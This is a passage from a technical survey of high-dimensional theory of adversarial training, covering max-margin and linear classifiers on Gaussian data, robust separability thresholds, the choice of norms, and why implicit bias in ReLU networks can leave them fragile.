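Robust accuracy may overstate the classifier's faults, because some attacks change the right answer. Moving a point from the first cloud towards the second makes it less typical of its class, so even an ideal classifier should be less sure of it. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate out such attacks by defining a consistent attack as one that leaves the input's true score unchanged. For two Gaussian clouds, the odds of the two labels depend on x only through μ·x, so a consistent attack must be perpendicular to μ.

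A consistent ℓ2 attack can exploit only the part of w that is perpendicular to μ, whose length is √(1 − ρ²) times that of w. The accuracy under such attacks is therefore Φ(V(ρ − ε₀√(1 − ρ²))). At ρ = 1 this is 97.7%, the same as without an attack, so any accuracy lost to unrestricted attacks there comes from those that change the evidence about the label. At ρ = 0.6 it is 76.4%, a loss of 12 percentage points, compared with 16 under unrestricted attacks. Poor alignment is thus a real fault of the classifier, and more data would reduce it. In a related model where a linear rule assigns the labels, Vilucchio and colleagues found that both kinds of error fall as δ grows and that the error under consistent attacks falls faster.

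### Reducing the problem to a few numbers

The formulas apply to any linear classifier. To use them for the max-margin classifier, one needs its ρ, and finding that directly means solving an optimisation problem with d unknown weights and n random constraints. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi avoid this with the Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem, which Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, developed from an older inequality by Gordon. The theorem concerns problems of the form

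min over w, max over u of u·Zw + ψ(w, u),

where Z is an n × d matrix of independent standard normal numbers and ψ does not depend on Z. It compares this problem with a simpler one,

min over w, max over u of ‖w‖₂ g·u + ‖u‖₂ h·w + ψ(w, u),

where g and h are random normal vectors with n and d entries. For 200 points in 400 dimensions, the original problem contains 80,000 random numbers and the simpler one contains 600.

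Gordon's inequality works in only one direction. If the optimal value of the simpler problem is very likely to be above some number, so is the original's. Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved the other direction for the case where w and u range over bounded convex sets and ψ is convex in w and concave in u, which allows them to swap the minimum and the maximum and apply the inequality again. As the dimensions grow, the two optimal values approach the same constant. Under some further conditions, the norms of the two solutions also approach a common constant.

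The max-margin problem fits this form. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi give each constraint a multiplier uᵢ ≥ 0 that penalises violations. Since yᵢxᵢ is μ plus noise, the random part of the data enters only through a product u·Zw. After the switch to the simpler problem, they can optimise over nearly everything and keep three numbers that describe w:

- its component along μ, which determines how far the average output lies on the correct side
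- its length ‖w‖₂, which determines how much the noise spreads the outputs
- its dual norm ‖w‖_q, which determines how much damage an attack can do

The accuracy formulas use exactly these three quantities. For most norms, one finds them by solving an optimisation problem in seven scalar variables, which are these three and four multipliers. The problem is convex in the variables it minimises over and concave in those it maximises over, so a computer solves it quickly.

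For ℓ2 attacks, the dual norm is the same as the length, and the problem shrinks further. Scale w to length 1 and let m be its smallest correct-side output on the training set, which is then the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. In the limit, the max-margin classifier has the largest m for which some ρ satisfies

δ · E[(m − ρV + g)₊²] ≤ 1 − ρ²,

where g is a standard normal variable, E is the average over g, and (t)₊ is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise.

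Alignment with μ gives each training point an output of ρV plus noise. Some of these outputs fall short of m, and the average on the left of the inequality measures the squared shortfall. The classifier makes up this shortfall by tuning the rest of its weight vector, whose squared length is 1 − ρ², to the noise in the individual training points. With few points per dimension, δ is small and the tuning uses little of that squared length. The classifier can then gain more margin by fitting the noise than by learning the direction of μ. A new point has different noise, so the margin gained by fitting the training noise doesn't carry over to it.

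### The threshold for robust separability

The same inequality determines when a training set is robustly separable. For ℓ2 attacks, that requires a classifier whose nearest training point is farther away than the budget, so one sets m = ε₀V and asks how large δ can be. The threshold is

δ* = max over ρ of (1 − ρ²) / E[(V(ε₀ − ρ) + g)₊²].

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi proved that the transition is sharp. As the dimensions grow, the probability that the data are robustly separable tends to 1 if δ is below δ* and to 0 if δ is above it. For V = 2, the threshold δ* is about 21 training points per dimension without an attack, 4.8 at ε₀ = 0.3 and 1.4 at ε₀ = 0.6.

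The threshold falls because a larger budget requires a larger output on every training point, so more points fall short and the classifier has less capacity for each. For general norms, rescaling the weights shows this. Data are robustly separable exactly when some w with ‖w‖_q ≤ 1/ε gives every training point an output above 1. As ε grows, this bound on the dual norm tightens and fewer weight vectors satisfy it. The general formula measures the set of allowed vectors by its spherical width, which is how far it extends on average in a random direction.

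Above the threshold, the robust max-margin problem has no solution, and adversarial training converges to finite weights. Training then affects accuracy quite differently than it does below the threshold.

### Large training margins and fragile test points

Below the threshold, the equations relate the training margin to accuracy on new points. The table gives their solution for the ℓ2 max-margin classifier when V = 2. The last column is for attacks with ε₀ = 0.3, a budget of 0.6.

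| Training points per dimension, δ | Distance to nearest training point, m | Alignment, ρ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.27 | 0.27 | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.55 | 0.51 | 84.5% | 66.1% |
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.74 | 93.0% | 81.0% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 94.4% | 83.8% |

In every row, the nearest training point is more than 0.6 from the boundary, so the classifier withstands all of these attacks on its training set. With 50 dimensions per training point, the margin is twelve times the attack budget, but the classifier gets fewer than half of new points right under attack. This is because their average distance on the correct side of the boundary is ρV, or 0.54, which is less than the budget. As the number of training points grows, the training margin shrinks by a factor of ten and robust accuracy rises by 36 percentage points. For this budget, robust accuracy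 passes 50% at about one training point for every 39 dimensions.

A large training margin is poor evidence of robustness when the number of dimensions greatly exceeds the number of examples. When classifiers are trained on datasets of different sizes, the one with the larger margin can even be less robust.

Even for a single training set, the max-margin classifier is not always the most robust choice for new points. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compare adversarial training with a much older method, linear discriminant analysis, which for two equally likely round clouds simply averages the vectors yᵢxᵢ. The average equals μ plus noise of squared length 1/δ, so its alignment is

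ρ = V / √(V² + 1/δ).

For V = 2 and δ = 1, this is 0.89. The averaging classifier then has a robust accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 81.0% for the max-margin classifier. At δ = 0.02 the two are nearly tied, at 47.8% and 47.6%. In the paper's own simulations with ℓ2 attacks, the averaging classifier was also more robust, though mostly by a small amount.

This advantage depends heavily on the data model. Averaging works well for round clouds of equal size, where each point carries the same kind of information about μ. The max-margin classifier depends most on the points that are hardest to separate, and in overlapping clouds those points tend to have the most misleading noise. The comparison still shows that maximising the worst training margin and learning a robust direction are different goals, even for a linear classifier and an ℓ2 attack.

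Accuracy in the table rises steadily with δ, with no sign of double descent. In some models, test error rises as the number of dimensions approaches the point where the classifier can fit the training data perfectly, then falls as more dimensions are added. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also saw no second descent for ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks. In their simulations, standard accuracy always fell as the number of dimensions per training point grew, although at different rates below and above the separability threshold. They note that double descent appears in a version of the Gaussian model without attacks, where the classifier sees only some of the relevant coordinates.

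### Attacks in other norms

The table covers both the ordinary and the robust ℓ2 max-margin classifier because they point in the same direction. For other attacks, the training budget matters. It can differ from the test budget, which is used only to compute robust accuracy after w is fixed. A training budget of zero gives the ordinary max-margin classifier.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi checked their predictions in simulations with 400 dimensions. They drew each coordinate of μ from a normal distribution with variance 1/400, which makes V about 1 and limits standard accuracy to about 84%. They trained linear classifiers with various budgets and sampling ratios and averaged 100 trials for each plotted point. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, they ran gradient descent on the attacked training loss. For ℓ1 attacks, gradient descent converges extremely slowly, so they computed its limit with a convex solver.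 The averages lay almost exactly on the theoretical curves, so the formulas are already accurate at 400 dimensions.

When the data were robustly separable, the results were as follows:

| Attack used in training | Effect of a larger training budget on standard accuracy |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 | None |
| ℓ∞ | Lowers it |
| ℓ1 | Lowers it |

Robust accuracy fell in all three cases when the training and test budgets grew together, since the attack itself was getting stronger.

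Standard accuracy equals Φ(ρV) whichever attack is used in training, so the losses in accuracy mean that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 training make the classifier less aligned with μ. This may be because the classifier gives up some alignment for a smaller dual norm. Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours classifiers that rely on a few coordinates, but the information in these simulations is spread over all 400. Training against ℓ1 attacks evens out the weights, although some coordinates of μ are much more informative than others.

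Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the perturbation budget. For ℓ∞ attacks, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that the averaging classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one at small budgets and less robust at large ones. For ℓ1 attacks, the averaging classifier's robust accuracy tends to zero as d grows, because a few of its weights become much larger than the rest, while the adversarially trained classifier keeps a useful level of accuracy.

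The ℓ∞ budgets in these simulations were ε₀/√d, so with 400 dimensions and ε₀ = 1, an adversary could change each coordinate by only 0.05. A much larger budget would defeat even the best classifier. When the weights follow the same normal distribution as μ, their ℓ1 norm is about 0.8√d times their ℓ2 norm, so an attack that changes each coordinate by 0.3 lowers the normalised output by about 4.8. The best classifier's average output is only 1, so its robust accuracy under this attack is below 0.01%. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that only this kind of scaling gives a meaningful problem in high dimensions. If the budget shrinks faster as d grows, the attack has no effect in the limit, and if it shrinks more slowly, the attack flips every label.

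### Stopping short of the maximum margin

Because the Gaussian clouds overlap, misleading training points might explain the max-margin classifier's weakness. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) tested a case without such points. They drew the inputs from a single Gaussian distribution and labelled each by the sign of its first coordinate, so a linear classifier with one nonzero weight can label every input correctly. They trained on 1,000 points in 8,000 dimensions against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.1, with a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the robust max-margin classifier.

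In this experiment, a moderate penalty gave better standard and robust accuracy on new data than the max-margin limit. Accuracy kept falling as the penalty shrank well past the point where the classifier withstood every attack on the training set. Running gradient descent for longer had the same effect, so stopping early also helped.

Attacks can introduce noise by pushing some training points across the true boundary. At this budget, the true rule would misclassify about 8% of the attacked training points. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with training attacks that never changed the true label, and the max-margin classifier was still worse. They also used the Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem to derive exact limits for both classifiers, which predict the same benefit from a penalty.

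They suggest an explanation based on the average margin. With a substantial penalty, training balances the average output over all the points against the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which favours a classifier with few large weights, like the true one. Near the max-margin limit, only the smallest output matters. In high dimensions the training points are almost perpendicular to one another, so raising the smallest output requires adjusting many weights to fit individual points. This increases the ℓ1 norm and therefore the damage from ℓ∞ attacks. Their simulations agree with this explanation, but they present it as a conjecture.

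Support also comes from an experiment in which mislabeling a moderate share of the training points surprisingly improved the robust accuracy of the classifier trained without a penalty. With enough wrong labels, the data were no longer robustly separable, so training could not reach a max-margin solution. A well-chosen penalty improved robust accuracy more, and the researchers don't recommend adding wrong labels on purpose.

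### Limits of the Gaussian model

Real data are not Gaussian, but this may matter less than one would expect in high dimensions, because a weighted sum of many coordinates is often close to normal even when the coordinates are not. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) derives similar formulas for data labelled by a noisy linear rule, where three summary numbers again determine the robust error. The paper defends its Gaussian assumption by citing universality results, according to which Gaussian inputs often give the same test errors as more realistic ones. Universality does not always hold, and *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) studies how it fails.

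The round shape of the clouds is a more serious restriction, because it removes any conflict between standard accuracy and ℓ2 robustness. Suppose that the noise has covariance matrix Σ, so that some directions are noisier than others. The most accurate linear classifier then has weights Σ⁻¹μ. According to *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), the most robust one against ℓ2 attacks has weights

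(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and the number τ ≥ 0 grows with the budget. The extra term makes the classifier rely less on directions in which the classes are close together but the noise is small.

The difference can be large, as in an example with two coordinates where the first has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second coordinate predicts the label better, but an attack with a budget of 0.2 can completely reverse its relationship to the label.

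| Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 40), the most accurate | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| (1, 0.57), the most robust | 85.5% | 79.6% |

Even with unlimited data, a method that learned the most accurate weights would be extremely fragile here, so a shortage of data can't be the only source of vulnerability. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi extend their theorems to unequal noise, but they assume that μ is an eigenvector of Σ, so multiplying μ by Σ changes only its length. Both optimal classifiers then point along μ, so this conflict cannot arise for ℓ2 attacks.

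The analysis also depends on the classifier being linear, because the worst attack lowers every output by the same known amount only in that case. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi suggest extending it to two-layer networks whose first layer has fixed random weights, because without attacks these networks behave like linear classifiers with noisier inputs. The extension would still not cover networks that learn their first layer.

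## Adversarial training beyond separable data, and the choice of norm

The max-margin theorems assume that some linear classifier fits the training data perfectly and that training runs to its limit. In practice, classes often overlap, and people usually penalise large weights. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) works out exactly how well adversarial training performs in high dimensions under these conditions. When the data are not robustly separable, training on attacked examples can improve standard accuracy as well as robust accuracy. The choice of which weight norm to keep small then depends on the data as well as the attack.

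### What determines the robust error

Taheri and colleagues study linear classifiers that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖_q) + λ‖w‖₂²,

where L is a convex, decreasing loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On robustly separable data, the solution approaches the robust max-margin classifier as λ shrinks to zero. This is easiest to see for the hinge loss, which is zero for exactly those weights that meet the max-margin constraints. Among these, a tiny penalty picks out the smallest. On other data there is no max-margin limit to approach.

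The analysis covers two data models. The first is a Gaussian mixture whose noise may be correlated and larger in some directions than in others. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi required μ to be an eigenvector of the noise covariance Σ, but Taheri and colleagues drop this condition. The second is a generalised linear model, in which all inputs come from a single Gaussian and the label depends on a score w*·x, where w* is an unknown vector of true weights. The label may be the sign of the score or random, as in logistic regression.

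In both models, three numbers again fix the robust error of any linear classifier. Two of them describe the rescaled weights Σ^½w, which put the noise in every direction on the same scale:

- a, the component of the rescaled weights along the informative direction, which is Σ^(−½)μ for the mixture and Σ^½w* for the linear model
- b, the length of the rest of the rescaled weights
- u, the dual norm ‖w‖_q of the original weights

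For the mixture, the robust accuracy is Φ((aκ − εu)/√(a² + b²)), where κ = ‖Σ^(−½)μ‖₂. For the linear model with sign labels, the correct-side output on a new point is a|S| + bG, where S and G are independent standard normal variables. The robust accuracy is the probability that this output exceeds εu.

The second formula implies that even a perfect classifier has limited robust accuracy. Scores near zero are the most common, so many points lie close to the true boundary. Suppose the noise is equal in all directions and the classifier has learned w* perfectly, so that b = 0 and, for ℓ2 attacks, u = a. At a budget of 0.5, its robust accuracy is the probability that |S| exceeds 0.5, or 62%, although its standard accuracy is 100%. When Taheri and colleagues simulated this model, adversarial training did not noticeably improve robust accuracy, but more data clearly did.

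To find a, b and u for a trained classifier, they use the same minimax theorem as Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi. The theorem reduces this to an optimisation problem in eight scalar variables for ℓ∞ attacks and nine for ℓ2 attacks.

For round clouds and ℓ2 attacks, robust accuracy depends on the classifier only through the ratio b/a. The training budget that minimizes this ratio is therefore best against every test budget, so there is no special reason here to train with attacks of the size one expects to face.

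Taheri and colleagues also conjectured, without proof, that robust separability has a sharp threshold in δ, and that this threshold falls as the perturbation budget grows. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi proved such a threshold for Gaussian mixtures, but their theorem does not cover generalised linear models. With noiseless sign labels, the training data are separable at any δ, but enough points near the true boundary will make robust separation impossible.

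### Training budgets and the amount of data

In their main simulations, Taheri and colleagues drew data from round Gaussian clouds in 200 dimensions and trained with the hinge loss, ℓ∞ attacks and a penalty of only 10⁻⁴. They tested each classifier on 3,000 new points and averaged the results over 20 runs. The results agreed closely with the predicted curves, and agreed equally well when each coordinate of the noise was +1 or −1 instead of normal. This supports their conjecture that the formulas hold beyond Gaussian data.

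Both kinds of error fell steadily as δ grew, with a second steep drop just after the data stopped being robustly separable and training could no longer reach a max-margin solution. The robust error approached the lowest that any classifier, linear or not, could achieve in this model.

The best training budget was typically larger than the test budget, and the excess was greatest when data were scarce. The effect on standard accuracy changed with δ:

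| Training points per dimension | Effect of ℓ∞ adversarial training on standard accuracy |
|---|---|
| Very few | None visible |
| Moderate | Raises it, at small training budgets |
| Very many | Lowers it |

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found a similar pattern for ℓ∞ attacks by varying the budget at a fixed δ. Standard accuracy falls while the data are robustly separable, starts to rise once the budget is large enough to end separability, and falls again at a still larger budget that depends on δ. For ℓ2 attacks, standard accuracy rises with the budget once separability ends, at every δ they tried. Taheri and colleagues also found that in the mixture a larger ℓ2 training budget always improved both standard and robust accuracy.

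At very small δ, Taheri and colleagues saw no effect of ℓ∞ training, while Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi report a loss. These findings are probably compatible. With very few points per dimension, the margin is many times the perturbation budget, so the budget barely changes the solution and any loss would be hard to see.

### How attacks in training can raise standard accuracy

It may seem odd that preparing for attacks helps on inputs nobody has attacked. The attack term ε‖w‖_q explains it, because it pushes the weights towards zero. Near zero, a smooth loss such as the logistic loss is almost a straight line, so minimising it amounts to maximising

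w·x̄ − ε‖w‖_q,

where x̄ is the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. For ℓ2 attacks the best direction for w is then x̄ itself. As the budget grows towards the length of x̄, where the weights vanish altogether, adversarial training turns into the averaging classifier, which for round clouds does better than the max-margin classifier.

The gain can be substantial. With class centres at distance V = 1 from the origin, the training data stop being separable at about δ = 3.7 points per dimension. The table compares three classifiers at that δ, using the formulas for round clouds.

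| Classifier | Alignment with μ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary max-margin | 0.61 | 73% | 62% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training near the largest budget | 0.89 | 81% | 72% |
| Best possible | 1 | 84% | 76% |

Most of the improvement here comes from moving away from the max-margin solution, and very little comes from the attacks themselves. Other ways of keeping the weights small might work as well.

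For ℓ∞ attacks, the same expression gives weight only to coordinates where x̄ is larger than ε in absolute value. At a moderate budget, this removes coordinates that are mostly noise. Close to the largest budget, only one coordinate out of hundreds remains, and a classifier that uses it alone is hardly better than guessing. This fits the rise and fall that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi observed.

With unlimited data, the ℓ2 budget stops mattering. Taheri and colleagues prove this for round clouds and the exponential loss, without a penalty. As δ tends to infinity, the average attacked loss becomes

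exp(ε‖w‖₂ − w·μ + ½‖w‖₂²).

For any length of w, this is smallest when w points along μ, and the best length is V − ε. Training with any budget below V therefore yields the same, correct direction, with the lowest possible robust error.

### Sparse data and the best norm

The ℓ2 penalty in these analyses may be a poor choice for ℓ∞ attacks. Faghri and colleagues' rule for training points was to keep the dual norm of the weights small. Tsilivis and colleagues asked whether this rule also holds for new points.

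They start from known bounds on the gap between training and test error. If training keeps ‖w‖_s below some limit W, an attack measured in the ℓp norm adds

(εW / 2√n) · max(d^(1/q − 1/s), 1)

to a central term of the bound. For ℓ∞ attacks q is 1, so the last factor is √d if one limits the ℓ2 norm and 1 if one limits the ℓ1 norm. Earlier authors concluded that the dual norm is the right one to limit. But W also depends on the choice of norm, because a limit that is too tight would exclude good classifiers.

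To account for this, Tsilivis and colleagues assume that some true weight vector w* labels every point correctly even under attack. They then bound the robust error of classifiers that maximise the robust margin on the training set. Leaving out a term that both bounds share, the bounds for ℓ∞ attacks are

- ‖w*‖₁ (√(2 log 2d) · max‖xᵢ‖_∞ + ε) / 2√n if the margin is relative to the ℓ1 norm
- ‖w*‖₂ (max‖xᵢ‖₂ + ε√d) / 2√n if it is relative to the ℓ2 norm

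The comparison depends on how many entries of w* and of the inputs are nonzero. The table gives both bounds in 512 dimensions, without the factor 1/2√n. "Sparse" vectors have four nonzero entries, "dense" vectors have 512, and all nonzero entries have size 1.

| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1 bound | ℓ2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 1,906 + 512ε | 512 + 512ε |
| Sparse | Dense | 15 + 4ε | 45 + 45ε |
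| Dense | Sparse | 1,906 + 512ε | 45 + 512ε |
| Sparse | Sparse | 15 + 4ε | 4 + 45ε |

When the true weights are sparse, each unit of attack budget hurts the ℓ2 solution eleven times as much as the ℓ1 solution. In the last row, the ℓ2 solution has the better bound without attacks but loses this advantage at a budget of about 0.27. When the true weights are dense and the inputs sparse, the ℓ2 solution has the better bound at every budget, even though the attack is an ℓ∞ attack. So the dual-norm rule is only a rule of thumb for new points, although it is exact for training points.

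These are upper bounds, and the true errors may be much smaller and may rank differently. Vilucchio and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving exact formulas for data labelled by a noisy linear rule, covering many combinations of attack norm and penalty norm. They find that penalising the dual norm can give significantly better accuracy and robustness than other penalties. When data is scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as attacks get stronger.

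### Mismatches from the optimiser and the architecture

Without an explicit penalty, the training method determines which norm stays small. Tsilivis and colleagues call the resulting loss of robustness the "price of implicit bias" and describe two sources of it.

The optimiser is one. They extend the result of Li and colleagues on gradient descent to steepest descent in any ℓs norm, with infinitely small steps. On robustly separable data with the exponential loss, adversarial training tends towards a solution of

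minimise ‖w‖_s subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖_q ≥ 1 for every i.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, coordinate descent (s = 1) therefore matches the attack and gradient descent (s = 2) does not. At the largest perturbation budget the data allow, however, every choice of s leads to the same classifier.

The architecture can also create or remove a mismatch. Tsilivis and colleagues consider diagonal linear networks, in which each classifier weight is wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ² and the trained parameters are aⱼ and bⱼ. For a given wⱼ, the smallest possible value of aⱼ² + bⱼ² is |wⱼ|, reached when one of the two parameters is zero, so keeping Σⱼ(aⱼ² + bⱼ²) small again keeps the ℓ1 norm of w small. Gradient descent on this network should therefore behave like coordinate descent on the plain classifier, although the theorem guarantees only a KKT point.

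In experiments on synthetic data, Tsilivis and colleagues compared the three methods under ℓ∞ attacks. They first ran coordinate descent without attacks to find the largest budget that the training set allowed, then trained each method at fractions of that budget. When both the true weights and the inputs were dense, the methods generalised about equally well without attacks. Under attack, with few training points, gradient descent on the plain classifier fell more than 20 percentage points behind the other two. The bounds had suggested no such advantage for small ℓ1 norms. With four nonzero true weights and dense inputs, the two ℓ1 methods generalised better even without attacks, and attacks at a quarter of the largest budget widened the gap.

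The exceptions were also fairly consistent with the theory. Coordinate descent did not beat gradient descent when the true weights were dense and the inputs very sparse. The average advantage of coordinate descent over gradient descent grew as the budget rose from zero to a quarter of the maximum, then shrank as the budget approached the point where the solutions coincide.

### The same comparison in neural networks

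For neural networks, nobody can determine the right norm from the attack in this way, so Tsilivis and colleagues tested only whether the optimiser makes a difference. They trained networks on subsets of MNIST with gradient descent and with sign gradient descent, using ℓ∞ attacks.

The first networks had one hidden ReLU layer and no bias terms, and classified images of the digits 2 and 7. Without attacks, the choice of optimiser hardly affected test accuracy. With an attack budget of 0.2, sign descent's robust test accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher on average over three random seeds, although both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images. Only gradient descent showed robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy declines late in training while robust training accuracy keeps improving. Tsilivis and colleagues think it plausible that robust overfitting comes from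 the implicit bias taking effect late in training, but they did not test this directly.

They then trained convolutional networks with bias terms on all ten digits, and this time gradient descent gave the higher robust accuracy. Its lead grew with larger budgets and fewer training images.

These experiments are good evidence that the optimiser affects robustness more when training includes attacks. They give little support to any particular rule about norms, because sign descent did best in the simpler network despite being a bad match for ℓ∞ attacks in a linear model. The experiments are also small, with one easy dataset and three seeds.

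### Features that differ in robustness

In the models with round clouds, every direction is equally noisy, so accuracy and ℓ2 robustness improve together. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, show how much this result depends on equal noise. They divide the input coordinates into blocks, each with its own variance, importance for the label, exposure to attack and protection during training. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so under the worst attack. Their formulas are exact in the limit where n and d grow together, and simulations in 1,000 dimensions agree with them.

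With a single block, adversarial training makes almost no difference once data are plentiful. Tanner and colleagues prove that, compared with ordinary training, adversarial training with any budget changes the standard and robust errors by at most a constant divided by δ. This agrees with the large-sample result of Taheri and colleagues for ℓ2 attacks. It is also consistent with the harm that ℓ∞ training did at large δ, because Tanner and colleagues measure attacks in Euclidean norms, possibly stretched along some directions.

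With two blocks, the benefit can persist however much data there is. Suppose the blocks are equally useful, but one has a smaller variance, so the same attack can distort it more. Shifting protection towards this fragile block raises the standard error and lowers the boundary error, which is the share of points that the classifier gets right without an attack but wrong under one. The robust error is the sum of these two errors. Tanner and colleagues prove that the shift reduces the robust error for small enough test budgets, but it may not for larger ones.

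Protecting all features equally works well in their model because a uniform attack does the most damage to fragile features anyway. They report similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

Whether protecting against an attack reduces accuracy depends on which directions the attack exploits. If it acts mainly on directions that are irrelevant to the label, a large enough training budget removes the boundary error entirely, because the classifier can ignore those directions. If it acts along the true weights, the classifier cannot ignore that direction without losing information. In that case, a single training budget is best, and one has to find it by trial.

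In all these models, more data per dimension increases robustness, up to a limit determined by the data and the attack. ℓ2 adversarial training leaves standard accuracy unchanged only for round clouds and robustly separable data.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the weights

If adversarial training helps mainly by shrinking the weights, an ordinary weight penalty might work as well with less computation. Tanner and colleagues tested this in a model with a single kind of feature by choosing the best ℓ2 penalty for each perturbation budget used in training. The error on unperturbed data still depended on the budget, so no choice of ℓ2 penalty made the methods equivalent. They also show that, for small budgets, adversarial training approximates ordinary training with two penalties, one proportional to the norm of the weights and one to its square.

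The two terms are easiest to see for squared error. If a linear model's prediction is off by e, the worst ℓ2 attack increases the error to |e| + ε‖w‖₂, and the squared error becomes

e² + 2ε|e|‖w‖₂ + ε²‖w‖₂².

The last term is an ordinary ℓ2 penalty. The middle one is a penalty whose strength depends on how large the errors currently are.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, tracked this interaction during training. The analysis covers stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once, so it never fits a fixed training set perfectly and has no max-margin limit. For squared error and inputs from a single Gaussian distribution, the robust error evolves, up to constant factors, like the error of ordinary training with an ℓ2 penalty and a learning rate that both adapt during training. If training converges, it reaches the solution of an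 ordinary ℓ2-penalised regression whose penalty strength can be computed from a fixed-point equation.

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) gives error bounds for adversarial training in kernel regression, which fits a linear model to transformed inputs. In this setting, one can choose the training budget without knowing how noisy the labels are, whereas the usual ℓ2 penalty has to be matched to the noise. A likely reason is that noisier labels cause larger errors, which strengthen the penalty through the middle term above. The bounds apply to the error at the training inputs, without an attack at test time.

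Exact results are much harder to obtain for attacks on the original inputs of nonlinear models. When a model applies a transformation φ to the input before the weights, there is generally no formula for the smallest value of w·φ(x + r) over the allowed perturbations r. Taheri and colleagues suggest approximating the loss by a linear function around each input, as the one-step gradient-sign attack does. This should work when the model is nearly linear over the allowed perturbations, but that is not guaranteed for a ReLU network.

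## The case that margin maximisation makes ReLU networks fragile

In a ReLU network, a larger parameter-space margin can bring the decision boundary closer to the training points, because keeping inputs far from the boundary may require larger weights. This cannot happen in a linear classifier without an offset. The 2022 theorem of Vardi and colleagues on non-robust KKT points predicts that training leads to networks with this weakness. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result from training points to new data.

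These theorems make implicit bias a serious candidate for explaining adversarial vulnerability because they rule out several simpler explanations. The classes are far apart, so a robust classifier exists. The network can be arbitrarily wide, so it doesn't lack capacity. Training succeeds in the usual sense, since the network classifies every training point correctly and, in the later result, nearly every test point too. The fragility comes from which of the many solutions gradient flow approaches.

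### Two networks that fit the same data

Vardi and colleagues introduce the idea with d training points in d dimensions, where d is even. Point xᵢ has √d in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. The first half have label +1 and the second half −1. Any two points are perpendicular and √(2d) apart, which leaves plenty of room for a boundary between them.

Consider two networks, each with one hidden neuron per training point and with the label yᵢ as that neuron's outgoing weight. In the first network, neuron i computes

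ReLU(2xᵢ·x/d − 1).

Each neuron's input is 1 on its own training point and −1 on every other, so exactly one neuron is active at each point and the network classifies every training point correctly. Moving a training point by a distance r changes each neuron's input by at most 2r/√d. If r is below √d/2, the point's own neuron stays active and the others stay inactive, so the classification can't change.

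The second network has no biases, and its neuron i computes

ReLU(xᵢ·x/d).

It has the same outputs on the training points, but at each of these points all the other neurons are now exactly at their thresholds, so a slight push in the right direction activates them. To attack a positive point, an adversary adds 4/√d to each of the d/2 coordinates that belong to negative points. Each negative neuron then outputs 4/d, and together they lower the network's output by 2, from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2√2, or about 2.83, whatever the dimension, and about half of it is enough to reach the boundary.

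| | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each input | 10 | 100 |
| Changes that cannot fool the network with biases | below 5 | below 50 |
| Change that fools the network without biases | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Squared weight norm with biases | 204 | 20,004 |
| Squared weight norm without biases | 101 | 10,001 |

Both networks have outputs of exactly 1 on the correct side, so the fragile network, which has smaller weights, has the larger parameter-space margin. Nearly all of the difference comes from the biases, which in the first network keep each neuron inactive on the other neurons' points. This makes the first network robust but adds nothing to the training outputs, so it doesn't increase the margin.

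The true gap in margin is even wider. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. With the factors that minimise the norm, the squared norm of the second network at d = 100 falls from 101 to 20, while that of the first stays at about 204.

The example shows that the two goals can conflict, but it doesn't show where gradient flow ends up, because neither network is a KKT point of the margin problem when the biases are trainable. To cover the networks that training converges to, Vardi and colleagues had to prove a result about every KKT point.

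### Every KKT point is fragile

Their theorem covers n training inputs of length √d with little correlation between them. Let p be the largest absolute inner product |xᵢ·xⱼ| between two different inputs. The theorem requires

n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

Perpendicular inputs have p = 0, so the theorem allows about d/3 of them, fewer than in the example above. Inputs drawn at random from a sphere typically have inner products of about √d, and the largest is somewhat greater. This limits n to roughly √d/log d, or only about a dozen points in 10,000 dimensions.

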